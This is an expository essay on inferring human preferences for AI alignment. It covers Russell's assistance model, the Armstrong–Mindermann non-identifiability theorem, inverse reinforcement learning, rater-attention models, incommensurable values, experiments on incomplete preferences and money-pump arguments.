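Russell also allows that people act against their own preferences. The Go champion Lee Sedol wanted to beat the program AlphaGo, but he played moves that led to his defeat because Go is too hard for anyone to play perfectly. Like the Boltzmann model, Russell's account therefore distinguishes preferring an option from choosing it.

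The distinction also affects how the machine's uncertainty works. Suppose an assistant considering whether to book Ana a holiday thinks there is a 70% chance that she would value the trip at +10 and a 30% chance that she would value it at −20. Booking without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = +1, which is better than doing nothing. If the assistant asks first and she answers correctly, it books only when she wants the trip, which raises the expected value to 0.7 × 10 = 7. A machine that is unsure what she wants therefore has a reason to let her stop it.

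Now suppose she gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, perhaps because she is distracted. Asking is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.3 × (−20) = 4.4, which is less than 7 but still better than booking without asking. The calculation assumes that Ana can be wrong about what she wants. If her answer were itself her preference, it could not be wrong, and the assistant would never need to consider whether she had misunderstood the question.

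So Russell's principles avoid the behaviourists' mistake. But they require the machine to work out which parts of behaviour reflect preferences and which reflect error, and the principles alone don't explain how.

### Preferences formed from reasons

Mentalism also brings Hausman and Russell closer to the critics. If a preference is an evaluation that takes everything relevant into account, it is a conclusion someone reaches by considering other things. Ana prefers tea tonight because of how she weighs taste against sleep. Hausman can treat her preference as real and as a cause of her actions, but it isn't the most basic fact about what she values. This agrees with much of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say about how people form preferences.

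Preferences can still be useful to an assistant even when people form them from other things, such as reasons. If Ana has thought carefully about two drinks, her preference reflects both her reasons and how she weighs them. An assistant that knew only her reasons might weigh them differently, so her preference may be the best single fact to know about that decision.

The concession matters more when she hasn't yet thought about the options. A rater who spends a few seconds comparing two answers has probably not considered everything she would regard as relevant, so her click may not express a preference in Hausman's sense. Russell's films raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Nobody has compared whole future lives in such detail, and a person who watched both films would have to work out what she thought of them. A machine can't observe that judgement in advance, and predicting it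 would require information about what she would notice in each life, what would matter to her and why.

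## Whether preferences can be read from behaviour

Russell's machine has to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. It can watch Ana take the tea or hear her ask for it, but it can't observe the preference behind her choice. Anyone who treats preferences as our evidence about values relies on the same inference. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's preferences, even for an observer who can predict everything that person will do.

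### Nine mornings in ten

Suppose Omar takes tea over coffee on nine mornings in ten. Under the Boltzmann model, the odds that he chooses tea are exp(βd), where d is the utility of tea minus the utility of coffee. The odds are 9 to 1, so:

βd = ln 9 ≈ 2.20

Many pairs of numbers satisfy this equation, including these:

| β | d | Omar, on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | likes tea more, and chooses rather carelessly |
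| 2 | 1.10 | likes tea more by a smaller margin, and chooses more carefully |
| −1 | −2.20 | likes coffee more, and usually takes what he likes less |

All of these combinations of β and d predict that Omar will choose tea on 90% of mornings. Watching him for another year would give a more exact figure for the product βd, but not for β or d separately.

Whether β is 1 or 2 may be only a matter of units. If β is the same for all of Omar's choices, we can double it and halve every difference in utility without changing how he ranks or trades off anything. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, notes that a change in the scale of rewards can cancel out a change in the scale of the noise. The sign of β matters much more, because an assistant that settled on −1 would infer the reverse of Omar's preferences and bring him coffee every morning.

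A negative β, which means that a person tends to choose the options they value less, sometimes describes people correctly, even though it looks absurd. In an example from Sotala, three-year-olds often point at the larger tray of treats and lose it as a result.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann generalise the problem to any kind of irrationality. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all her biases and mistakes as well as her skill. If π is everything she would do in every situation, then:

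p(R) = π

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that the observer already knows the agent's policy, π, completely, so further observation cannot help. It then proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner (a map from reward functions to policies) produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that produces π for every reward function meets the condition.

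Many of these pairs are ridiculous. Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three, which they call degenerate. For Omar they would be:

- He cares about nothing, so his reward is always zero, and his planner produces his usual behaviour regardless.
- He gets a reward of 1 for whatever he actually does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the highest reward available. On this reading he has never made a mistake.
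- He gets −1 for whatever he actually does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the lowest reward available. On this reading he has never done anything he wanted.

They apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and co-authors to show how much could be lost through this ignorance. Suppose one drink is worth +1 to Omar and the other −1, and an assistant doesn't know which is which. If it always brings tea, it may lose 2 every time compared with bringing the better drink. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average whichever drink he likes. No other policy can guarantee a smaller average loss, so the best guarantee is half of the worst possible loss.

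### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this method does not work for inferring preferences from behaviour. Each theory in their analysis pairs a set of preferences with a way of choosing actions based on them, and they measure the pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

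If a planner and reward function fit Omar's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function generates that behaviour, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But the degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour, since each needs only a description of what Omar does and a short instruction such as "do this whatever the reward". They are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.

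A related argument starts with the planner and reward function that match our own judgement of what Omar wants and where he goes wrong. We can put a minus sign in front of the reward function and have the planner reverse the sign again before doing anything else. The behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell Omar from someone who has exactly the opposite desires and acts against them as effectively as Omar pursues his own.

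Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible account of someone has to include how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so an account of someone's mistakes contains information about whoever is judging them.

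A NIPS 2018 reviewer objected that the submitted version assumed this extra complexity without justifying it, and that the constant defining "about as simple" could be large, which would greatly weaken the result. The reply on complexity convinced the reviewer, though the published argument is still mostly qualitative. The result about opposite desires doesn't need the conjecture, because even if the sensible pair were the simplest, its opposite would be almost as simple.

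Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that degenerate pairs of planner and reward function still score well if we count a program's running time along with its length. Someone could also get around a rule that rejects any pair with nearly all its complexity in the planner, or nearly all in the reward function, by using one degenerate pair for half of all situations and another for the rest.

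However, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and in some languages the sensible pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann set these languages aside as unreasonable, but such languages may be useful to an engineer. If a system could describe human motives as briefly as people do, it might find the sensible pair by choosing the shortest description. Its language would then contain the assumptions that the behaviour could not supply.

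### What remains unknown if people are rational

Most research on identifying rewards concerns a milder problem. It assumes that we know the planner, for example that people follow the Boltzmann model with a known β, and examines which reward functions would still produce the same behaviour.

Some of the differences between such functions are trivial. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an agent doesn't care whether we state its rewards in dollars or cents, or whether we add the same amount to every state. Adding a constant is harmless, though, only if the agent can't change how long the task lasts. For example, someone who receives an extra reward of 1 for every minute at a party has a reason to stay longer.

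A less trivial change moves reward from one step to another. Ana walks to work either along a lake and then through a rose garden, or along two streets. Suppose the lake and the garden are worth 2 each, while the streets are worth 1 and 2. She chooses the park route because 4 is more than 3. Now add 5 to the lake and subtract 5 from the garden. The park route is worth 7 − 3 = 4, so she behaves exactly as before. Researchers call this potential shaping:

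R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Here Φ assigns a number to each state, s′ is the state that follows action a, E is the average over where the action might lead, and γ is the weight given to the next step. In the example, γ is 1, and Φ is 5 at the end of the lake and 0 everywhere else. Ana loses whatever she gained by entering a state when she leaves it.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002), and Cao and co-authors (2021), with showing that potential shaping is essentially the only remaining ambiguity under a Boltzmann-like model in a fixed environment. Other groups, including those of Kim and Skalse, have varied the assumptions. If rewards can also depend on where an action leads, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that we can also move reward between an action's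 possible outcomes without changing behaviour, as long as the average stays the same. A lottery ticket that gives 10 with a probability of 0.1 is then equivalent to one that gives 1 for certain. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that we can freely change rewards in situations the person never reaches.

We can often resolve this milder ambiguity by watching people in new circumstances. Suppose a new gate lets Ana walk straight from the lake to her office without crossing the garden. Under the original rewards, the lake is worth 2, so she will now take the streets, which are worth 3. Under the altered rewards, the lake is worth 7, so she will keep to the park. We can therefore tell which rewards are right by watching her next walk. Richer questions can also help. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that choices among three options at a time are enough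 to work out how people's scores for different options vary together.

None of this helps when the planner is unknown. Omar's planner covers every situation he could be in, so an Omar with the opposite desires and the opposite planner would behave exactly as he does in every new environment.

Assuming that people are roughly rational can still work very well in practice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps team that fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The team used it to infer how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and hills, and improved the overall quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Route choice suits the assumption because most drivers want to arrive soon and a bad recommendation delays them by a few minutes. Decisions about whether to travel at all are harder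 to interpret. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that an apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare or a lack of transport.

### When attention varies

The usual model of raters' comparisons effectively fixes β at 1 for every question. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies what happens if β depends on how easily raters can see the difference between two answers. In this model, the log odds of choosing the first answer are:

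ℓ = η + βΔ

Δ is how much better the first answer is by the standard a careful rater would apply. β measures how much raters attend to that difference, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring longer answers. An even split between raters could mean that the two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious mistake that hardly anyone noticed.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even if most raters judge each pair correctly. Suppose answer A is the best, B is second and C is third. In a version of Xing's example, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C because C's fault is easy to spot when compared with B. The standard model gives C a score of 0, A about 0.98 and B about 1.11. It ranks B first because B beat C by a much wider margin than A did, although most raters preferred A to B.

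Xing proves that if both the attention and the defaults are unknown, comparisons fit any set of values. If we make the modest assumptions that there are no defaults and that attention is never negative, the majority's choice shows which answer of each pair is better, but not by how much.

Xing also checked whether any single set of scores could explain 15,001 votes between pairs of language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. If one set could, the log odds around any loop of comparisons would add up to zero, apart from chance variation. The part that did not fit was 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single set of scores was correct (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, and it may come from mixing different people and questions rather than from uneven attention. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to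 p = 0.06.

Response times may help to separate close calls from hidden differences. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest, while a single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the gap. This result may not carry over to judging answers, where a rater might spend a long time on a pair because it is close, because it is complicated or because she was interrupted.

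### Evidence other than choices

Many people first react to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by thinking that it refutes only a crude behaviourism. Veedrac, in the exchange about *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, complained that the theorem treats people as arbitrary programs. Humans are physical creatures, and we know a lot about them. Even if two mathematical descriptions are equally simple, a competent person pursuing good outcomes may still be more likely than a perversely incompetent one pursuing bad outcomes.

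The objection is right that the theorem does not prove that people have no real preferences, and that it doesn't cover evidence about what happens inside them. But it remains open whether such evidence can identify their preferences without further assumptions.

The theorem also covers the easiest method, which is to ask Omar, because speaking is behaviour. If Omar always acted against his own desires, he would say that he prefers tea if saying so got him the drink he didn't want. To use his answer as evidence, we have to assume that he understands the question and usually tells the truth. Nearly everyone would accept that assumption, but it doesn't come from his behaviour alone.

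Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of a poker player called Alice to consider whether looking inside a person's head would reveal her preferences. Alice has a strong hand that Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She matches his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he will. Her decision fits both desires, even though they are opposites. If we could read the program in her head, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would first have to know which part of the program represented the cards, and nobody has labelled the parts of a real brain.

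Neuroscience provides some evidence about which choices are mistakes. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, considers two theories of why young people start smoking. In one, they are pursuing stable long-term aims and make no mistake, while in the other, cues such as the sight of a cigarette temporarily overpower their long-term interests. Both theories predict the same smoking, the same response to expected price rises and even the same stated wish to stop. Zhu proves that brain measurements can distinguish such theories if the theories imply different brain signals for the same choices, but finds that existing studies of adolescents don't meet the conditions for this. He adds that no measurement can establish which of a smoker's interests ought to count as her welfare.

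Evolution is a weaker guide to what people want. It may explain why people like sugar and fear snakes, but people's goals can differ from what natural selection favours. For example, many people use contraception. We could instead generalise from what evolved creatures tend to want, but we would first need to know what some of them want.

### Assuming that people think as well as they can afford to

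Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more systematic answer, resource rationality, which treats many apparent biases as sensible uses of limited time and computing power. Habits, for example, spare people from planning every action afresh. People who overestimate the risk of dramatic events may be considering only a few possibilities and making sure to include the extreme ones. A system that assumes resource rationality gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. It can also infer the goal behind a failed plan by allowing for the person's limited time to think.

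This helps exclude some of the degenerate readings of Omar. If he always took the worse option, he would have to work out which option was better and then waste that effort. If he cared about nothing, he would have no reason to think at all. The reading in which he never makes mistakes is harder to exclude, because he gets a reward for whatever he does and wastes no effort.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, a utility function could give 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to everything else. They suggest that resource rationality should also count against utility functions that are hard to compute. But if we assume Omar never errs, his reward function takes little longer to compute than his behaviour does. We still need some limit on what people can plausibly want, such as a rule that rewards must depend on broad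 features like taste or cost.

Armstrong and Mindermann had already dismissed resource rationality, arguing that it would be extremely difficult to apply and would require assuming that human goals are roughly those of evolution. The objection about evolution applies only to versions that explain biases by how they helped our ancestors, not to a model of someone's limited planning time. Still, people's behaviour can't prove that they are resource-rational, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that resource rationality "may avoid" the problem.

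### Writing the assumptions in

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer preferences from behaviour, a system needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. These assumptions can't come from observation alone. People must share many of them, since we routinely judge one another's mistakes and often agree. Armstrong's plan for constructing a utility function is one attempt to write them down.

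Sometimes one small assumption is enough to infer a preference from behaviour. If we assume that β is positive, Omar prefers tea. But the same assumption gives the wrong answer for the three-year-olds, so we have to decide which exceptions to allow. A commenter on Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines an AI that observes people drinking coffee and avoiding heroin. The AI might infer that someone drinks coffee only because she can't wake up without it, and would prefer to drink less. It might equally infer that people avoid heroin by mistake, because anyone who tried it would want more. Both theories fit what people do now, so to accept the first and reject the second, we need a view about which later desires count as the person's own.

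Manipulation raises a similar difficulty. If a misleading advertisement persuades Omar to buy a blender, we can say that he wanted one, or that the advertiser overrode what he wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both descriptions fit everything he does, whether or not he sees the advertisement. An advertising system that uses the first description will infer that its advertisements make people happy.

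A designer doesn't have to specify every bias in advance. Rohin Shah and co-authors have tried starting with a planner that is close to noisily rational and adapting it to the systematic errors in observed behaviour. This still assumes that the person is close to rational, which rules out the possibility that Omar has the opposite desires, because he would then be too far from rational.

Language models may be a more practical source of assumptions. They are trained on enormous amounts of text in which people explain one another's motives, excuse mistakes and accuse each other of self-deception. A model's answer to why Omar takes tea nine times in ten will almost certainly be that he likes tea. Building this knowledge into a model of human decisions, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, would replace thousands of handwritten rules with one general assumption, that people's ordinary explanations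 of each other are roughly right.

This seems the most promising of the replies, but it has drawbacks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A model trained on human text learns such disagreements, so somebody has to decide whose explanations it should use. It may also learn common errors, such as assuming that anyone who stays in a bad job must like it.

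### What each side can claim

A defender of preferences can reply that every science needs assumptions, as physicists do to read their instruments. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong answers by comparing general relativity with a theory on which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could refute the angel theory without also refuting general relativity, but an engineer can use either to build the same satellite. By contrast, two theories of Omar's preferences can predict the same behaviour and still lead an assistant to act differently, bringing him tea under one and coffee under the other.

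One commenter noted an exception, which is that somebody who cared about angels would act differently depending on which theory of gravity she believed. Theories that make the same predictions can still lead us to act differently if they differ on something we care about, and in alignment they differ on what people want.

The appeal to ordinary science is therefore only partly right. Astronomy relies on a theory of lenses and is not refuted by that, and preferences are likewise not refuted as a starting point because inferring them requires assumptions. But astronomers can often check their lenses on objects they can also inspect up close, whereas nobody can inspect a preference this way. A system might therefore predict people's behaviour perfectly for years without anyone discovering that it had inferred their preferences wrongly.

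Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison seems hasty, because if preferences are real states of mind, as mentalists believe, then whether Omar likes tea is a question of fact. We may need further assumptions to answer it, but they could be ordinary psychological ones. Hume's argument applies more clearly when we have to decide whether a smoker's craving or her wish to stop should guide an assistant.

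The defenders can therefore claim that it is reasonable to infer preferences from behaviour, provided that they state and test their assumptions. They can't claim that behaviour alone reveals what people prefer, or that more data of the same kind eventually would. For many purposes, a partial answer is good enough. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes that RLHF can produce useful systems even though the data only partly determine the reward.

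The critics would face the same difficulty if they tried to infer reasons or values from behaviour. Their model adds more hidden steps, because a choice depends on which values a person applies, how she weighs them and how she acts on the result. If Omar turns down a promotion, he may care more about his family than about money, or he may care more about money but have misjudged what the job would pay over ten years.

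One point in the critics' favour is that even someone who starts with preferences has to use reasons and values to find out what those preferences are. When designers decide that avoiding heroin is not a mistake, for example, they usually appeal to health, freedom from addiction or what the person would say she cares about, none of which is contained in a list of her choices.

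## Whether one ranking can represent plural values

Even if we could read someone's preferences without error, we would still have to write them down. Alignment researchers usually do this with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a utility function can't represent someone who prefers neither of two options but doesn't regard them as equally good.

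Critics draw two conclusions from cases like this. One is that a utility function represents people's preferences poorly. The other is that preferences represent people's values poorly, however we write the preferences down. These conclusions are easy to confuse because people who care about several things often have trouble ranking their options.

### Two careers and a small raise

Philosophers often call two options incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that some use the word more loosely, for options we can rank without being able to say how much better one is.

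The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Leila, as we'll call her, has thought carefully about both careers and prefers neither. We can test whether she values them exactly equally by raising the lawyer's salary from £50,000 to £51,000. Leila prefers the better-paid law job to the original one, so if she valued the original job exactly as much as music, she should now prefer law to music. But she still prefers neither, so she didn't value the original careers equally.

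In *The possibility of parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) calls this the small-improvement argument. It implies that no three numbers can represent Leila's preferences. If music and law at £50,000 had different numbers, she would prefer one of them. If they had the same number, law at £51,000 would have a higher number than music, and she would prefer it to music. Her preferences are incomplete, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't apply to them.

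This version of the argument is about Leila's preferences, and economists and decision theorists were discussing similar arguments by the 1950s. Raz made a claim about the careers themselves, that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Someone could accept that Leila has a gap in her preferences and still think one career would be better for her.

Philosophers who reject Raz's claim explain the example in other ways. Some think Leila could rank the careers if she knew enough about how her life would go in each. Others, including John Broome, think that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Counting the hairs of a borderline bald man doesn't settle whether he is bald, and learning more about the careers may not settle which is better. Broome also argues that vagueness and incommensurability can't coexist, but other philosophers have found many counterexamples to a principle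 he relies on.

Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but she thinks we can still compare them. She thinks they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". In her argument, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart, whom we can therefore compare with Mozart. Chang thinks that one small difference in a single respect can't make comparable people incomparable, so we can work back up the series and conclude that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. This argument is open to doubt, because similar reasoning by small steps seems to prove that a man with no hair isn't bald.

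An assistant advising Leila would need to know which explanation is right. If she is ignorant, the assistant should help her find out more about the two careers. If the careers are on a par, or it is vague which is better, more information may not help. Wlodek Rabinowicz, who analyses value in terms of the preferences that reason requires or permits, holds that a person may rationally prefer either of two options that are on a par. If the careers are on a par, then, the decision is Leila's, and an assistant that had already assigned a higher number to one of them would be making it for her.

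### Looking for gaps in the laboratory

A gap is hard to detect from someone's choices. Leila will end up in one career or the other, and to an observer this will look like a preference. Economists have therefore designed experiments that let people avoid choosing.

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, asked 55 people at Maastricht University to bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns, with a prize of €15. One urn held a known mix of 100 red and black balls, and the other held an unknown mix. Each person made 21 such decisions, and the number of winning balls in the known urn changed by five each time. They could choose either urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a random device picked the urn.

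Someone who thinks the unknown urn offers a 40% chance of winning should choose the indifference option at most once, when the known urn has exactly 40 winning balls. Someone who can say only that the chance is between 33% and 47% might choose it three times, at 35, 40 and 45 balls. Cettolin and Riedl excluded people who made an obviously bad choice at either end of the list. Of the 35 people who remained, 48% chose the indifference option more than once.

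To check whether these people were just careless about small differences, the researchers ran the experiment on a new group, replacing the unknown urn with a guaranteed payment of €7.50. This time, 90% chose the option at most once. For a third group, the researchers raised the prize for the unknown urn to €20. People then tended to choose the option when the known urn had more winning balls, as we would expect if they were comparing the urns and could not decide between them.

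But some people may simply like leaving a decision to chance. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, ran a further experiment to distinguish this from incomplete preferences. Among people with the unusual pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete and about a third as if they liked to randomise. The rest fitted both explanations. Since about half of all participants had shown the pattern, this suggests that roughly a quarter had incomplete preferences and no taste for randomising.

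Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) took a more direct approach in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*. They asked 639 Americans, recruited online, to compare 50 pairs of gambles whose payouts depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. People could rank one gamble higher, rank the two the same, or say they didn't know. An algorithm would later use their answers to choose a gamble for them from a new pair, ignoring pairs where they had said they didn't know. A careless guess could therefore leave them with a gamble they liked less.

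In this experiment, 39% of people reported at least one gap, and those people averaged only 3.3 gaps in 50 comparisons. Gaps made up about 3% of all comparisons.

### Missing preferences and unknown ones

Nielsen and Rigotti checked whether these people were merely unsure, for instance about how likely a verb was. They asked them to estimate the chance and say whether they were certain. Of those who were uncertain, 43% had reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were certain. In another version, they told people the exact odds, and the share reporting gaps stayed the same. They concluded that most of the gaps came from people's tastes, in this case how much risk they liked to take, and not from their beliefs.

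This doesn't fit well with Cettolin and Riedl's results, where the gaps nearly disappeared once everyone knew the odds. The difference may be due to the questions. People may find it easier to compare a gamble with a guaranteed €7.50 than with another gamble, and someone who can't decide may be more willing to say "I don't know" than "I am indifferent".

It is harder to rule out that people had preferences but didn't know what they were. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked people why they had reported gaps, 75% said they didn't know which gamble they preferred. People could give that answer whether they had a preference they were unaware of or no preference at all.

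The best evidence that some preferences were missing comes from another part of the experiment, in which the same people had to choose one gamble from every pair. Their choices violated transitivity far more often than when they could decline to choose, and 95% of people reversed at least one clear preference they had stated when declining was allowed. The reversals were most common for the pairs that other people said they couldn't rank. If people had settled but hidden preferences, we might expect their forced choices to be more consistent. Still, random mistakes between gambles they valued almost equally could produce some of the same pattern.

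A utility function seems to be a good approximation for simple bets, where Nielsen and Rigotti think forced choices reveal people's tastes fairly well. But when they made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, 76% of people reported a gap in their preferences. Comparing two long chatbot answers is more complex still, so raters may often have no preference between them, although these experiments didn't test that. If raters have to pick one anyway, a designer can't tell their arbitrary choices from their considered ones.

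The experiments therefore suggest that a utility function can be a poor way to represent preferences. They provide little evidence about plural values, because all the participants were trying to win money. A person can have gaps in her preferences even when only one thing is at stake.

### Keeping a promise

A reward function scores each step separately, so it can't easily express preferences that depend on the past. For example, suppose Omar would rather help a friend move house on Saturday if he promised to on Friday, but would rather rest if he made no promise.

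Suppose also that the description of Saturday doesn't mention what happened on Friday. For Omar to prefer helping after a promise, we need:

R(promise) + R(help) > R(promise) + R(rest), so R(help) > R(rest)

For him to prefer resting when he hasn't promised, we need:

R(no promise) + R(rest) > R(no promise) + R(help), so R(rest) > R(help)

No reward function can satisfy both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss this problem in reply to researchers who argue that we can frame any task an intelligent agent could accomplish as maximising reward. This framing works only if each state's description includes everything relevant about the past. David Abel and co-authors (2021) and Michael Bowling and co-authors (2023) have since stated this requirement formally.

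A designer can fix Omar's case by adding "owes help" to the description of Saturday, but she has to know in advance that promises matter. She would have to do the same for any other value that depends on the past, such as wanting one's life to make sense as a story.

Unlike a simple reward function, a utility function can score whole weekends, so it doesn't have this problem. It could assign 3 to promising and helping, 2 to resting without a promise, 1 to helping without a promise and 0 to breaking a promise. However, scoring whole histories soon becomes impractical. If Omar made one choice between two options every day for 30 days, there would be 2³⁰ possible histories, or more than a billion. No system could learn a separate number for each, so a system would need some simpler structure.

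### Formalisms that keep history or gaps

Reward machines provide such a structure for preferences about the past. A reward machine has a few internal states and moves between them when certain events happen. Omar's could have two states, one for when he owes help and one for when he doesn't, with different rewards for resting in each. Designers can also write rules in temporal logic, such as "whenever Omar makes a promise, he eventually keeps it". Both methods can represent promises compactly, but a reward machine that outputs a single number still can't represent gaps in preferences.

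We can represent gaps by giving each option several scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, where she may fall into severe poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Suppose staying scores 8 for freedom and 3 for security, and moving scores 2 and 9. If one option is better than another only when it scores at least as high on both and higher on one, neither staying nor moving is better. Raising the security score for moving to 9.1 improves that option but still doesn't make it better than staying. The scores reproduce the pattern in Leila's preferences.

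This rule leaves too many gaps, though. A third country with 7.9 for freedom and 9 for security would be unranked against staying, although almost anyone would accept such a small loss of freedom for so much security. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann proposed a theory of incomplete preferences that can solve this problem. It represents a person by a set U of utility functions instead of a single one:

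A ≽ B if and only if E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] for every u in U

Here E[u(A)] is the expected utility of A. Suppose the person gives freedom a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and security the rest. If the weight is 0.4, staying scores 5.0 and moving to the second country scores 6.2. If it is 0.6, staying scores 6.0 and moving scores 4.8. Neither option scores higher under every utility function, so she has no preference between the two. But moving to the third country scores 8.56 at a weight of 0.4 and 8.34 at 0.6, higher than staying in both cases, so she prefers it to staying.

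Other formalisms also produce partial orders, which rank some pairs of options and leave others unranked. Interval-valued utilities give each option a range of scores. Conditional preference networks record preferences that depend on circumstances, such as red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and need not rank every pair of meals.

We could adopt any of these formalisms and still treat preferences as basic. Someone could hold that Leila's values consist of her partial ranking and that an assistant should aim only to satisfy it. Vector-valued rewards, which give each option several scores, come closest to what the critics want. Each score could stand for a value the person would recognise, like freedom, and the system would then have to model how she weighs these values against each other. But a system could also use whatever scores best predicted her choices, and those scores might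 not correspond to anything she cares about.

### From law to music and back

Defenders of utility functions can accept that people have gaps in their preferences but argue that these gaps are irrational, so a model of what people would want after careful thought should not include them. The usual argument that gaps are irrational is a money pump.

1. Leila has an offer of a law job at £51,000.
2. A dealer offers to swap it for a place in an orchestra. She prefers neither, so she has no objection and accepts.
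3. The dealer then offers to swap the orchestra place for a law job at £50,000. Again she prefers neither, and she accepts.

Leila now has a worse version of the job she started with. Unlike the stamp collector with circular preferences, who wanted each swap, she could have refused either swap without going against her preferences, so the trap is weaker.

The argument for completeness matters because much of the case for expected utility depends on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard Gustafsson's 2022 version of the money pump arguments as the most extensive. Gustafsson first argues for completeness, then uses it to argue for transitivity, continuity and independence.

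Elliott Thornley has pointed out that an agent with gaps can avoid the loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Leila may still swap law at £51,000 for the orchestra. When the dealer then offers law at £50,000, she remembers the better version she gave up and refuses. She ends up with either the better-paid law job or the orchestra, and prefers neither to the other.

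Sami Petersen has developed a more formal rule, under which an agent compares whole plans in advance. Leila would reject any plan that ends with law at £50,000, because another plan ends with law at £51,000. She could then choose any of the remaining plans and stick to it.

Under these rules, Leila's choices depend on which offers she has already turned down. If she had started with the orchestra place and nobody had offered her law at £51,000, she could have accepted law at £50,000. An observer who saw only her latest decision might conclude that she preferred music in one case and law in the other. To model her correctly, the observer would have to allow for the gap and also know her earlier refusals.

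### Whether Leila would fill the gap

In September 2024, Jeremy Gillen argued online with Tan Zhi-Xuan about whether an agent following such rules would keep the gaps in its preferences. Gillen thought the agent would choose to complete its preferences if it could commit in advance and change the probabilities of its future decisions. He used the example of an AI that could trigger its own shutdown, but we can adapt it to Leila.

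Suppose Leila will receive a law offer, with a 90% chance that it comes from a good firm and a 10% chance that it comes from a poor one. She prefers the good firm to the poor one but has no preference between either firm and music. Whatever the offer, she plans to toss a coin and choose music on heads. Her overall chances are:

| Plan | Good firm | Poor firm | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin either way | 45% | 5% | 50% |
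| Always refuse the poor firm, and refuse the good firm 44.4% of the time | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The alternative plan gives her the same chance of music and replaces the poor firm with the good one. It seems clearly better by her own standards, so she should commit to it. But she will then always choose music over the poor firm, although she has no preference between them. Someone who valued music and the good firm equally, and preferred both to the poor firm, could follow the same plan.

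Zhi-Xuan doubted that agents should assign probabilities to their own future decisions, and held that Leila can plan from the start for either the better-paid law job or the orchestra without ever ranking one above the other. Gillen replied that incomplete preferences are useless under Petersen's rule. An agent following the rule picks one of the acceptable plans arbitrarily and then behaves as if its preferences were complete, so a designer might as well pick a complete ranking at the outset.

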